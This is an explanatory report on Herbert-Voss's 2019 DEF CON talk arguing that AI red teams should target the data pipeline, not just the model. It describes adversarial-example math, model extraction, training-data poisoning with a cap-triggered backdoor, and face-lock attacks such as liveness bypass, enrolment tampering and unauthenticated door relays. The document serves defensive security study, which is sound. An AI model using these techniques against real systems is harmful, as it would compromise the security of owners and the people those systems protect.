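# Ariel Herbert-Voss's DEF CON talk "Don't Red-Team AI Like a Chump"

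## The talk and the ideas it assumes

*Don't Red-Team AI Like a Chump* is a 45-minute talk that Ariel Herbert-Voss gave on 9 August 2019 at DEF CON 27, part of a large annual hacker conference series. It is about how to red-team artificial intelligence systems, which means attacking them as a real adversary would, but with the owner's permission, to find their weaknesses. Herbert-Voss argued that the popular ways of attacking AI targeted the algorithm, and that red teams should instead target the system around it, above all the steps that process its data.

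Herbert-Voss was then a PhD student at Harvard University working on adversarial machine learning, the study of how learning systems behave under deliberate attack. The biography in the August 2019 conference programme also lists affiliations with the MIT Media Lab and the Vector Institute, an AI research centre in Toronto. It describes Herbert-Voss as a co-founder and co-organiser of the AI Village, DEF CON's section on AI and security. A later biography, InfoconDB's *Ariel Herbert-Voss*, adds a research post at OpenAI.

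### What the abstract claims

In the abstract, Herbert-Voss writes that the hype around AI had made AI-based systems "a tasty target for folks looking to cause major mischief". Herbert-Voss argues that most of the popular attacks proposed against AI target the algorithm and ignore the system that runs it, and that the threat model behind them does not hold up in realistic scenarios. The main examples are facial detection and self-driving cars. Herbert-Voss also argues that a red team will do better if it treats the data processing pipeline as its primary target.

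"Algorithm" here can be taken to mean the trained model and its mathematics. An algorithm-level attack works only on these, while a system-level attack can use any part of the deployed product, including the camera, the database, the software that passes data to the model, and the person who acts on the answer. The data pipeline is the series of steps that takes data from its source, through processing and the model, to a decision.

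Counting papers and talks could test the first claim. Testing the second would take experiments on real products or records of real attacks. The advice about the pipeline needs separate evidence, because a weak attack on the algorithm does not by itself make the pipeline a good target. The wording is milder than the title, since "primary" leaves room for other targets and "most of the popular proposed attacks" covers much less than all attacks.

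The phrase "facial detection" is ambiguous. Strictly, it means finding where a face is in a picture, and identifying the person takes a second model. Harang (2019), in slides for a tutorial at the same conference, separates the two steps: one model detects the face so that software can crop it, and another turns the crop into an embedding, a list of numbers that the software compares with stored lists for known people. The abstract does not make clear whether Herbert-Voss meant only detection or used the phrase loosely for the whole process of recognising people.

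### The venue and the surviving records

The talk was part of DEF CON's main programme, not an AI Village session, although Herbert-Voss had helped to found the Village and had spoken there the year before (AI Village, 2018). jgamblin's *Defcon 27 JSON Schedule* preserves a machine-made copy of the conference's speakers page, which lists the talk in Track 1. *PTP at DEF CON 27*, the security firm Pen Test Partners' list of its staff's appearances, puts the numbered tracks under "Main Stage" and the villages under a separate heading.

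The Village's schedule also suggests that the talk was not a Village session. AI Village (2019) does not list Herbert-Voss, and it lists other speakers for that hour. At 11:00 Siwei Lyu was halfway through a half-hour talk on fake media made with AI, and at 11:15 Lauren Putvin began a 45-minute session on exploring data in Python. The video archive that holds the recording adds a prefix to the titles of Village sessions, such as the AI Village's *Misinformation Keynote*, but not to Herbert-Voss's title. A notice that Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2019) posted in November mentions the conference but not the Village.

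The venue matters a little for how to read the argument. Track 1 had a more general audience than the Village, which existed to bring AI and security together. In *AI Village at DEF CON 27*, Dark Tangent describes the Village's workshops on applying AI to security, presentations on attacking and defending such systems, and panels on privacy and transparency. Other Track 1 talks that Friday covered the electronics of the conference badge, a flaw in Apple's iOS, and a tool for abusing software that configures servers. People who came for those would know how to break into a network but might never have computed a gradient. Advice to look at the whole system would have been close to what they already did.

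The video portal of TIB, Germany's national library of science and technology, lists the recording under Herbert-Voss as *Don't Red Team AI Like a Chump*. The entry has an abstract but no transcript, and no slide deck appears to be public. This report's account of Herbert-Voss's argument is based on the abstract, which is the same in the portal, the copy of the speakers page and the conference index InfoconDB. DEF CON tagged the session "Demo, Tool", so the audience could expect a demonstration and some software, but the abstract does not describe either.

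### Red teams, threat models and access

The term "red-team" in the talk's title comes from military exercises in which a red side plays the enemy and a blue side defends. Security teams borrowed it for authorised attacks on an organisation's computers, buildings and staff. Slides from the AI Village on red-teaming machine learning give the ground rules: everything is in scope, attackers act "rationally and economically", and the exercise follows a scenario from start to finish. Under these rules, a red team has no reason to prefer a clever attack to one that takes less money or effort.

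"Red-teaming" has since gained a second meaning, which can mislead people who read the title today. As chatbots spread, people began to use the term for typing prompts into a language model to draw out bad answers. *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, treats the two as different kinds of test that cannot replace each other, and observes that most DEF CON visitors with a security background would still think of breaking into networks. Herbert-Voss gave the talk years before ChatGPT and emphasised deployed systems, so the title almost certainly uses the older sense.

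A threat model describes who the attacker is, what they want, and what they know and can reach. For a malware filter, the attacker might be a criminal who wants to get one particular program past the filter, can rewrite the program's file at will, and learns only whether the filter blocked it. Changing any of these conditions can change which attack makes sense. The abstract's complaint about a "threat model" is therefore more specific than a complaint that the attacks do not work, because an attack can work perfectly for the attacker it assumes even if few real attackers fit that description.

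The term AI researchers argue over most is what the attacker knows about the model. An attacker with white-box access knows the model's internals, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs. Clark (2019) reported in *Import AI*, a newsletter on AI research, that the Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition, announced at DEF CON that same week, invited people to slip malware past several detectors. The organisers would give entrants each model's parameters and source code, which criminals rarely get from an antivirus company. RAND, the American policy research organisation, relied on white-box attacks in a report on fooling military AI and called them the attacker's best case.

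An attacker with only black-box access is in a weaker position but can still succeed. If they can send many queries, they can use the answers to build a copy of the model, which is called model extraction. They can then work out an attack on the copy with full knowledge of its internals and try it on the original.

### Adversarial examples

The abstract most plausibly refers to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly and deliberately so that a model gets them wrong. It does not use the term, but adversarial examples were the best-known algorithm-level attack at the time and were within Herbert-Voss's specialty.

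An exact definition takes little notation. Let x be an input, which to the model is a list of numbers, called features. For a photograph they are the brightness values of each pixel in red, green and blue. Let f(x) be the model's answer. An adversarial example is an altered input x + d, where the change d satisfies

|dᵢ| ≤ e for every feature i, and f(x + d) ≠ f(x).

The number e caps how far any single feature may move. Researchers start from an input that the model gets right and choose e small enough that a person would give the original and the altered input the same label. The two conditions do not guarantee that the labels will match, so a person has to judge that.

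The definition accepts any wrong answer. An attacker who wants a particular one, say a school bus that the model labels as a hummingbird, can look for the d that minimises

(h(x + d) − 1)² + ‖d‖²,

where h is the model's score for "hummingbird" on a scale from 0 to 1. The first term shrinks as the model becomes surer that it sees a hummingbird, and the second keeps the change small.

Finding a suitable d by trial and error would be hopeless, because a photograph has hundreds of thousands of features. Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy gave a very cheap shortcut in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2015), the fast gradient sign method:

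d = e · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)).

J is the loss, which measures how wrong the model's answer is, given its parameters θ, the input x and the correct label y. The gradient, ∇ₓ J, shows which small changes to the input most increase the loss. It has one number per feature, which is positive if raising that feature increases the loss and negative if lowering it does. The sign function keeps only the sign of each number, and the attacker moves every feature by the full amount e in the direction that sign indicates.

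Discarding the sizes and keeping only the signs is the best choice under this kind of cap, as long as the loss is close to a straight line near x. Call the gradient for feature i gᵢ. A small change d then raises the loss by about the sum of the products gᵢdᵢ. Each product is at most e·|gᵢ|, and it reaches that maximum exactly when dᵢ has size e and the same sign as gᵢ. The method is called "fast" because it needs only one gradient calculation. In the paper's famous example, a faint pattern added to a photograph of a panda led an image classifier to label it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. By 2019 researchers mostly used stronger methods that apply the same principle in many small steps, so the formula itself is of historical interest.

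A linear classifier shows why such tiny changes add up. Suppose it has 1,000 features, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and multiplies each by a weight of either plus 0.1 or minus 0.1. It adds up the results and answers "stop sign" if the total is above zero. The attacker lowers every feature that has a positive weight by 0.01 and raises every feature that has a negative weight by 0.01. Each feature has moved by one hundredth of its range, and each move takes 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 off the score. Together they take off

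1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1.

An image that scored 0.6 now scores −0.4, so the model no longer labels it a stop sign. The model would still label an image that scored 3 a stop sign, so the attack changes close decisions first.

Random noise of the same size barely changes the score. If each feature moves up or down by 0.01 with equal chance, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically shifts by about 0.001 × √1000, or 0.03. The deliberate change shifts it about thirty times as much, only because all its parts push the same way. That ratio is the square root of the number of features, so it grows with the size of the input. This calculation holds only roughly for deep networks, which are not linear, but their inputs are far larger. Xu (2018), in *Magic Tricks for Self-driving Cars*, attacked an object detector that takes images of 416 by 416 pixels in three colours, or 519,168 features.

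All of this assumes that the attacker can compute the gradient, or a decent estimate of it, and can set each feature to a chosen value. The formula does not account for cameras, file formats or people who might notice something odd.

### Why these results dominated discussion in 2019

The literature on adversarial machine learning was already large when Herbert-Voss spoke. USENIX's *ScAINet '19 Conference Program* (2019), for a workshop on AI and security where Nicholas Carlini of Google gave a keynote three days later, puts it at over 1,000 papers, growing by more than one a day. That count includes work on attacks on training data and privacy, so the number of papers on adversarial examples alone is smaller.

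Hackers had taken up the subject too. *Deep Learning Blindspots*, a talk at the German hacker conference 34C3 (the Chaos Communication Congress), had already described adversarial machine learning as a big area of research, for large companies as well. The AI Village published a series of explainers on its website, including one on gradient attacks. Anish Athalye spoke at DEF CON 27 about computer processors, but his biography also mentioned "turning a turtle into a rifle", a reference to a model turtle that image classifiers mistook for a gun.

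Part of the appeal was surely practical. A researcher needs only a published model, some pictures and a modest computer, and can skip the slow process of getting permission to attack a company's product. The result is a pair of images that anyone can understand quickly and a success rate that the next paper can beat. The National Academies, the American scientific advisory body, also say the general technique can work against image recognition, audio transcription and malware detection. Xu's 2018 DEF CON talk fits the pattern closely. Xu attacked a published detector while an intern at the Chinese technology company Baidu, and the slides include a warning that the work is a proof of concept and is not aimed at any maker of autonomous vehicles.

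Other subjects got attention alongside adversarial examples, though. The Village's own 2019 programme included five sessions on misinformation and faked media, and a system-level talk by Barton Rhodes on securing Kubeflow, a toolkit for running machine learning on clusters of servers. Specialists already knew about the pipeline, too. In the National Academies' account, the researcher Nicolas Papernot points out that attackers have opportunities at every step of it.

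## Why attacking the algorithm alone can be the wrong test

In the abstract, Herbert-Voss says what is wrong with the popular attacks on AI and what red teams should do instead, but leaves the reasoning in between for the talk. A plausible reconstruction has four premises:

1. Most of the popular attacks on AI target the algorithm.
2. These attacks assume knowledge and control that real attackers seldom have.
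3. In a deployed system, other steps stand between the model's error and any harm.
4. Attackers take the cheapest route to their goal.

Therefore, a red team that tests only the algorithm is running the wrong test.

The abstract states the first premise and, in different words, the conclusion. The rest of the argument is a reconstruction, which a later talk partly supports. In *Practical Defenses Against Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Herbert-Voss set out to contrast the conditions of academic attacks with those of attacks on deployed systems. That contrast fits the premises about access and intervening steps, but it doesn't establish what Herbert-Voss said in the 2019 talk.

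Limited access makes an attack on the algorithm hard to carry out, and the intervening steps make a successful attack less useful. But these points are not enough without the argument's most important premise, that there are easier ways in. If a difficult attack on the model were the only way in, a red team would still have to test it.

### Earlier criticism from researchers

Academics had made a large part of this argument a year before the talk. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that papers on defending models against small changes to their inputs had mostly studied "abstract, toy games". Co-author Ian Goodfellow had helped devise the fast gradient sign method, so the criticism came from within the field.

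Gilmer and colleagues found the same rules in well over fifty papers. The attacker receives a randomly chosen input, may change it only slightly, and wins if the model then gets it wrong. They looked for a real product whose attackers would need to make unnoticeable changes, and did not find a compelling one. Spammers, for example, compose their images from scratch. People who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing matches crop the picture or film a television screen, because their viewers do not mind.

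Gilmer and colleagues objected that the rules restrict attackers too much, since a real attacker can make large and obvious changes. This differs from the premise about knowledge and control, which is that the rules allow attackers too much by giving them access to the model's internals. Both can be true, and a threat model with both faults is a poor guide to what an attacker will do.

The software security specialist Gary McGraw made a similar point in an interview published two months before the talk, The Parallax's *Freshly (un)retired, Gary McGraw takes on machine-learning security (Q&A)* (2019). He called existing work on attacks important but said that it "really doesn't get to the design aspect".

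*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) later reviewed all 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning that four leading security conferences accepted from 2019 to 2021. Only 20% of the papers included experiments on real machine learning systems, 63% used image data, and 27% did not mention economics. This supports the first claim in the talk's abstract fairly well, although the sample leaves out hacker conferences and the machine learning conferences where many attacks first appeared. The review also found a growing number of papers in which attackers target something other than the model.

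### What attackers know and control

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) anonymously surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. They asked whether a third party could reach the training data, the model, its inputs and its outputs. Only 4.1% of respondents described a system that gave outsiders the access needed for a white-box attack with adversarial examples, while 34.6% described one that gave the access needed for a black-box attack.

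These percentages measure the opportunity for attack. Nobody attacked the systems, so some of the 34.6% might resist an attack, and some of the others might have openings their owners don't know about. The sample leans towards Europe and North America, and the researchers put the margin of error at about 6%.

A black-box attacker also needs enough queries. Grosse and colleagues compared what respondents allowed with the smallest number of queries that published black-box attacks had needed:

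| Queries open to an outsider | Respondents | Published attacks needing that many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |

The remaining 19.1% did not answer. Most published attacks need a few hundred queries, but companies tend to allow either almost none or an unlimited number. An attack that needs 100 queries would still fit the limits of about 29% of the systems, because that figure includes systems with higher limits.

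So the premise is strong against white-box attacks and much weaker against black-box ones. Model extraction, which means building a copy of the target model, makes up for much of the missing access because an adversarial example that fools the copy often fools the original too. In *Zen And The Art Of Adversarial ML*, slides for a security audience, Pearce (2021) called copying "the most fundamental attack primitive" and recommended it "all the time". It has worked against a commercial product, Proofpoint's spam filter. The filter left data about its decisions in the emails it processed, and attackers used the data to build an imitation and then wrote messages that got past the real filter.

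That last case comes from Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, a 2025 conference paper on when companies should pay for models that resist such attacks. They respond that the rest of Proofpoint's detection system was untouched and kept the overall risk low. They also cite tests in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, against 100% for attackers with perfect knowledge. But a 33% success rate would still be very good for a spammer who can send thousands of messages.

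### Between the model's error and the harm

Facebook's spam filtering is a well-documented example of intervening steps. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Facebook's parent company, Meta, describe a system with four layers, where a typical research paper would describe a single classifier that reads a post and blocks it or lets it through. The first layer checks whether a script or bot is acting, the second whether the account got its access legitimately, and the third whether the account behaves like a normal user. Only the last layer judges the content, and it contains the models that researchers usually attack.

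The layers also limit what the attacker can learn. A blocked spammer usually cannot tell which layer caught them, and the response may be a ban, a puzzle to solve or nothing visible for a while. The check for automation also catches people who repeatedly query the model to work out an attack. Someone with a perfect adversarial image has therefore solved only the last of four problems. However, the case study describes the design without measuring how much spam gets through, and the same paper warns that a complicated system can still be easy to fool.

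### A road sign

Self-driving cars were one of the two examples in Herbert-Voss's abstract. A classifier judges single pictures, but a car approaching a junction takes many. Suppose that an altered stop sign fools the model in 80% of frames, that the car looks at ten frames, and that it stops if it recognises the sign in any one of them. The attacker then has to fool all ten. If the frames were independent, the chance would be

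0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107, or about 11%.

An attack that looks strong on single images would fail on about nine approaches out of ten. Real frames are not independent, though. They show the same sign in the same light from nearly the same angle, so a sign that fools the model once will probably fool it again a moment later. Suppose the altered sign fools 95% of frames in good light, which covers 60% of approaches, and 57.5% of frames in the other 40%. The average is still 80%, but the chance of fooling all ten is now

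0.6 × 0.95¹⁰ + 0.4 × 0.575¹⁰ ≈ 0.36.

If the frames were perfectly correlated it would be 80%.

The rule for combining frames matters just as much. If the car goes by the majority, an attacker who fools 80% of independent frames will fool at least six out of ten about 97% of the time, so combining frames makes this attack more reliable. These figures don't describe a real car, but they show that we can't infer much about a vehicle from the success rate on single images without knowing how the vehicle uses those images.

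Physical experiments are the obvious objection to this argument. Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues altered actual stop signs, and a 2019 paper by Morgulis and colleagues is titled *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*. Herbert-Voss seems to have taken such attacks seriously. According to the security company Veracode, the 2020 talk skipped theoretical approaches that do not work in real life, and its examples of bad inputs included stickers on the road that confuse a Tesla's autopilot. The premise therefore cannot be that the intervening steps always stop an error. They sometimes do, and one has to test the whole car to find out whether they will.

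Gilmer and colleagues gave a different answer, which holds whether or not the altered signs work. They pointed out that the changes in Evtimov and colleagues' study were easy to notice and took a lot of effort and expertise. An attacker who does not mind being noticed could put a bag over the stop sign, cover it with a picture of another sign, or knock it over. Stop signs also blow down in the wind, and some junctions that need one don't have one. A safe car therefore has to cope with a missing stop sign, and a red team can test whether it does by covering a sign with a bag.

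People will notice a bag over a sign and take it off, while a few odd stickers might stay up for months. An altered sign can also give the car false information, such as a wrong speed limit, while a covered sign only hides information. A picture of a speed limit sign can mislead the car too, but it is easier to spot than stickers. An attacker who wants to do damage quietly over a long period therefore has some reason to alter the sign, even though that is harder.

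An attack can cause harm even when the model is right. Apruzzese and colleagues describe a study in which Nassi and colleagues guessed that carmakers tune their detectors to prioritize human silhouettes, and showed that real cars stop for flat "phantom" figures. As Apruzzese and colleagues read it, the car responded correctly, and the attack worked because of a policy its developers had chosen. A test that counts only misclassifications would miss this attack.

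### A face check

The best way to attack a face recognition system depends largely on what the attacker wants and who else is watching. Gilmer and colleagues consider a checkpoint that admits only people on a list. Researchers had designed patterned glasses that made a recognition model mistake the wearer for someone else. If the checkpoint has a guard, fooling the model may not be enough, because the guard may compare the visitor with the photograph that the system brings up. A good prosthetic disguise would work better because it would fool both the model and the guard.

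Raff and colleagues make a similar point about a hat with a printed sticker meant to defeat face recognition. The inventors' own results show that it worked much less well on models other than the one they designed it for. A strange sticker on the forehead also attracts the attention the wearer hoped to avoid.

An attacker can take simpler routes than attacking the algorithm. If a face recognition system does not check that a live person is in front of the camera, an attacker can hold up a photograph. They can also take false papers to the enrolment desk and have their own face registered under another person's name. The model then recognises the face correctly, but the database has the wrong name for it. A red team would not find this error by computing gradients, however long it spent.

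The most expensive real case that Raff and colleagues reviewed looks much more like the photograph than the glasses. Criminals in China stole pictures of other people, used deepfakes to make the faces respond as a live person would, and got through the face check on a government tax system. They then issued invoices under the stolen identities and obtained $77 million. The case shows that a convincing fake of the right face was enough, without a pattern optimised against the model. It doesn't show that the model is irrelevant, since the thieves used AI and deceived the face check. Raff and colleagues suggest fingerprints or, better, registration in person with a cryptographic key, neither of which would make the face model harder to fool.

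An optimised disguise makes more sense where a camera scans a crowd for banned people and nobody is watching the screen. The attacker cannot hold up a photograph, and enrolment does not help someone who is already on the list. But they can wear any disguise that looks ordinary, which gives them far more freedom than the standard threat model, where only small changes are allowed.

### The cheapest route

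The red-team ground rules on the AI Village's slides already assume that attackers behave economically. Apruzzese and colleagues tried to check this against real attacks. They examined the July 2022 logs of a commercial detector that uses several image classifiers to find phishing pages (fake sites that collect passwords). Out of hundreds of thousands of pages, the detector had marked 9,174 as uncertain and passed them to human analysts. Two of the researchers went through 4,600 of these to find 100 that could conceivably be adversarial examples.

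None of the 100 phishing pages clearly required the attacker to compute a gradient. Attackers had restyled the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23 and cropped images on 20, and some pages combined several tricks. Sixteen pages had no company name. Phishers have used such methods for decades to stop software from reading the text in a picture.

The researchers admit that they cannot prove how any given page was made. They also looked only at pages the detector was uncertain about, which would exclude a really good adversarial example because it would be classified as harmless with high confidence. The study is therefore good evidence that simple tricks are common, but much weaker evidence that sophisticated ones are rare. A search of the AI Incident Database, which held over 1,600 reports, returned two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning", but victims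 may not notice such attacks or may not describe them in those words.

Their third case study is about how to measure the cost of an attack. In a 2021 competition, contestants had to alter ten phishing pages so that they looked the same but got past seven detectors. Four teams managed all 70 evasions. The winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, needed only 320 queries. They had planned to copy the detectors, but that would have taken too many queries, so they relied on their knowledge of web pages instead. The third-placed entrant used 608 queries but worked alone and finished on day 12, while the winners made their last submission on day 42. The winners spent part of that time waiting deliberately, so the dates exaggerate the difference in work. The fourth team used 9,982 queries, mostly automated and probably with little human effort. Researchers who count only queries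 would rank the winners' method first, but a criminal who pays for people's time might well prefer the fourth team's.

Security engineers reasonably object to this argument. They try not to rely on an attacker's ignorance or laziness, because a system that is safe only for that reason may not stay safe. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that researchers should study attackers with perfect knowledge, but they reply that a company cannot afford to defend against everything and reasonably starts with the attacks it is most likely to face.

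Raff and colleagues turned this into a calculation. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary model, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs cₙ and a successful attack costs cₐ. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and that the robust model gets attacks wrong only as often as it gets anything else wrong. The two models cost the same when

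cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp = cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + cₐp(1 − A + z).

If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the equation reduces to z = pA. With 95% accuracy and attacks making up 1% of inputs, the robust model is worth having only if it loses less than 0.95 percentage points, keeping its accuracy above 94.05%. Training it can also take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power, which the equation leaves out. On this basis, they advise most companies against training one.

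The answer changes quickly if attacks cost more than ordinary errors. In general, the break-even loss is

z = cₐpA / (cₙ(1 − p) + cₐp).

If a successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary error, the company can give up 8.7 points of accuracy. If it costs a hundred times as much, the company can give up 48 points. Raff and colleagues say the costs can differ by orders of magnitude, for instance when a fraudster moves a loan abroad. They also relied on their own judgement to estimate how often each kind of attack happens. The equation helps show what a company has to find out, but it cannot settle the question for companies in general.

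They also concede that if a company keeps improving its ordinary security but does nothing about its models, attacking the model will eventually become the easiest attack left. They say this matters most for governments, banks and suppliers whose models end up in other companies' products.

Testing the model itself can also matter when a company sells it to anyone who wants it. Cylance's antivirus product was available to home users, so people could take it apart. They found a list that the product used to avoid blocking harmless programs and copied text from it into malicious files, which the detector then let through. Raff and colleagues conclude that a more robust model was one of the few workable remedies. A red team would have been right to test that model thoroughly, though people found the successful attack by reading the software around it.

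## The data pipeline as the target

A red team attacking the data pipeline looks for any step between the source of the data and the final decision that an outsider can change, read or skip. One example, which is not from the abstract, is an office door lock that recognises employees' faces. A camera takes a picture, and software crops the face and checks that it belongs to a live person. A model then computes an embedding, which the software compares with those stored when employees enrolled. If the closest match scores above a threshold, the software opens the door.

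In symbols, the door opens if

maxᵢ s(m(p(x)), tᵢ) ≥ τ,

where x is the picture, p the pre-processing, m the model, tᵢ the stored embedding of employee i, s the similarity score and τ the threshold. An adversarial example changes x and leaves everything else alone. An attacker who can add a record tᵢ, lower τ, replace m or send the door its command directly doesn't need a clever x.

### From the camera to the door

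Anyone at a door with a face recognition lock can choose what to show the **camera**. In *Identified and Authorized*, Ciancaglini, Costoya and colleagues tested four commercial face recognition devices for the security company Trend Micro. One device unlocked when shown a photograph of an enrolled user on either of two iPhone models, but not on seven other phones. A red team that tried only one phone could easily have concluded that the device was safe.

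The camera may also read things other than faces. Securelist's *QR code SQL injection and other vulnerabilities in a popular biometric terminal* describes a terminal that also accepted QR codes. When researchers at the security company Kaspersky showed it a code containing a fragment of a database command, the terminal treated them as a valid user. According to Kaspersky (2024), customers use these terminals in offices, hospitals and nuclear plants. A red team should therefore list every kind of input the camera accepts and test how the software handles each.

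**Pre-processing** includes the liveness check, which is meant to reject photographs. Installers and administrators can usually adjust it, but sometimes other people can too. On one device that Ciancaglini and colleagues tested, anyone who reached the settings menu could switch the check off without a password. On another, the serial number printed on the back was enough to get the administrator's password from the maker's cloud service. A red team would try to change these settings as an ordinary visitor and see whether anybody noticed.

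The **enrolment records** can be changed by the staff who register employees, the server that distributes the records, and anyone who can impersonate either. One device identified itself to its server by sending an unencrypted secret, which still worked two weeks later. Ciancaglini and colleagues could use this secret to register a new person or make a user an administrator, and the server passed the change on to every connected lock.

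An attacker can also tamper with existing records. Insinuator's *Windows Hello for Business The Face Swap* (2025) describes an attack on Microsoft's face login for companies. The researchers swapped the identities attached to two stored records, which let a local administrator's face unlock another user's account. Biometric Update's *Security researchers find biometrics vulnerability in Windows Hello for Business* describes an optional Microsoft protection, Enhanced Sign-in Security, that blocks this kind of attack. For the door lock, a red team would check whether one person can add or swap a record without anyone else's approval.

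The supplier and whoever provides its pictures mostly control the **training data**. In *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, a collection of research from the security company NCC Group, Anley trained a simple face recogniser to admit Anley and no one else, then added pictures of various people in flat tweed caps to the "access granted" examples and retrained it. The new model still admitted Anley and refused strangers without caps, but it let in almost anyone who wore one. An accuracy test on ordinary faces would probably not have revealed this.

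Anley controlled the whole training set, which an outsider rarely does. If the lock is never retrained after installation, an attacker has to poison the training data through the supplier. A red team would ask where the training pictures came from and whether the lock retrains on the faces it scans at the door.

The model is also a file, and anyone who can replace it can do more than cause recognition errors. Anley shows that several common file formats can contain code that runs as soon as software loads the model. Some training servers accept jobs from anyone who can connect, because their designers assumed a closed network. Anley often found training and live systems in the same cloud environment, which makes that assumption unsafe.

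The file may also be easy to steal. Anley says companies fairly commonly leave models in cloud storage with lax permissions. An attacker who downloads one gets white-box access without sending a query, so the low share of systems that offer such access on purpose somewhat understates how many are exposed. A red team would check who can read and replace the file, and whether the lock verifies the file's origin before loading it.

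An installer sets the **threshold**, and a reasonable value for a small office can be too low for a large one. Suppose that a stranger matches any given employee with a probability of 1 in 10,000. With ten employees, the chance of matching at least one is about 0.1%. With 500 it is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%,

if the comparisons are independent. One stranger in twenty could then open the door without any attack at all. A red team would test the lock with the real number of enrolled employees, and would check whether someone could lower the threshold unnoticed.

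The last stage is the **output to the door**. In one product that Ciancaglini and colleagues tested, a server recognised the face and sent an "open" command to a relay near the door. The relay required no credentials, so anyone on the local network could open the door without showing a face. The manufacturer fixed this in devices produced from August 2020. A red team would test whether the door opens in response to commands from anything other than the lock.

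These tests show that easier ways in existed, but not that the face models were strong. Kaspersky's researchers found 24 vulnerabilities, all ordinary software flaws such as unchecked database queries and memory errors, but they did not look for adversarial examples. The devices also differed a good deal. Ciancaglini and colleagues tested four, and on one of them they could not add a user or impersonate the server, although they could still read personal data from its network traffic.

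The relay and the database flaws have little to do with AI. A relay without a password would be just as bad if the lock used a keypad, and any competent security tester should find these flaws. But the liveness check, the face records, the training data and the matching threshold exist only because the lock uses a model. A tester who knows networks but not machine learning could overlook them, and a machine learning researcher could overlook the relay.

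### Flaws between the components

Testing each stage separately is not enough, because some flaws arise only when the stages work together. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) reports findings from attacks on deployed machine learning systems with millions of users. The team had full access to the software and the models. They were unlikely to dismiss adversarial examples, since Ivan Evtimov had earlier helped to make the altered stop signs.

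They found that vulnerabilities often came from the ordinary program logic that combined the outputs of several models. For example, one model might fail to stop an invalid input, and the next would then process data it was never designed for. In the door lock, the embedding model returns a list of numbers for any picture, even one of a wall. If the face detector lets the wall through, the lock will still compare it with the employees. Improving the accuracy of each model does not fix this kind of error.

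Even with full knowledge of the system, the attackers seldom succeeded on their first attempt. Evtimov and colleagues therefore suggest that a system should stop answering after several wrong inputs. When they showed a physical adversarial object to a video system, the model's predictions varied widely from frame to frame. A lock could treat such variation as a warning. The finding also suggests that the frames in the earlier road sign example would not be perfectly correlated, although it doesn't show how close to independent they would be.

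Updates are a less obvious problem, because if the supplier replaces the embedding model, the new model's numbers may not be comparable with the stored ones. If they aren't, the lock has to keep running the old model until everyone has enrolled again. Evtimov and colleagues saw such dependencies delay repairs, leaving known vulnerabilities open for long periods. They had more success leaving the model unchanged and adding separate defences in front of it, which they could update quickly.

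This is probably the best support for Herbert-Voss's advice from inside a real product, but Evtimov and colleagues do not name the product or count the flaws. They also give a reason to keep attacking the algorithm. The checks that reject invalid inputs are often models themselves, and the team found them less robust than the models they protect, so an adversarial example might be the best way past a liveness check.

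### From hardening the model to checking its inputs

*Machine Learning Model Hardening For Fun and Profit* (Herbert-Voss, 2018), a slide deck from more than a year before the DEF CON talk, shows a pipeline that takes raw data through feature extraction, training and testing to a model that answers queries. But the attacker in these slides has only black-box access and targets the model. The four threats are adversarial examples, model extraction and two ways of recovering training data, such as a person's photograph from a face recognition service or a credit card number from a model that memorised it. Herbert-Voss writes that "most attacks are trying to get at information held in the model".

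The slides call differential privacy the most reliable defence so far. It adds calibrated noise so that nobody can tell much about any one record from the results. A randomised procedure M satisfies it if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set of results S,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S).

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. With ε = 0.1, adding or removing one person's record can raise the probability of any result by at most 10.5%. Herbert-Voss notes that the method is slow but its guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the model's parameters. It works well against someone trying to extract a training photograph, but it would not stop someone who swaps two enrolment records or sends a command to the relay.

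By August 2020 Herbert-Voss had turned to attacks people had carried out on deployed systems. In the abstract for the 2020 talk on practical defences at the security conference Black Hat, Herbert-Voss complains that hype has reduced the subject to "gradient-based comparisons of blueberry muffins and chihuahuas". Veracode's recap of the talk divides the attacks into bad inputs and model leakage.

The bad inputs included messages that Twitter bots posted to influence cryptocurrency trading systems, and product ratings that click farms inflated. Neither attack requires access to the model or knowledge of its gradients, because the attackers only have to write to a source that the system relies on.

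The main example of model leakage involved fraud in Android apps. Attackers published fake apps to record how real people behaved, then trained a model to imitate that behaviour so that fraud detectors would not recognise the fake activity. Unlike in the usual form of model extraction, the attackers learned from users rather than from the detector's outputs, so limiting queries to the detector would not have stopped them.

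Veracode lists three defences:

| Defence | Example or reported effect |
|---|---|
| Accept only approved inputs, or block known bad ones | A company whose trading system had read the bots' messages switched to an allow list |
| Check the data against several signals | About 75% fewer false positives in face recognition with two cameras |
| Give users coarser outputs | A 60% reduction in the ability to reverse-engineer a model, in one case |
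| All three together | About 85% fewer attacks |

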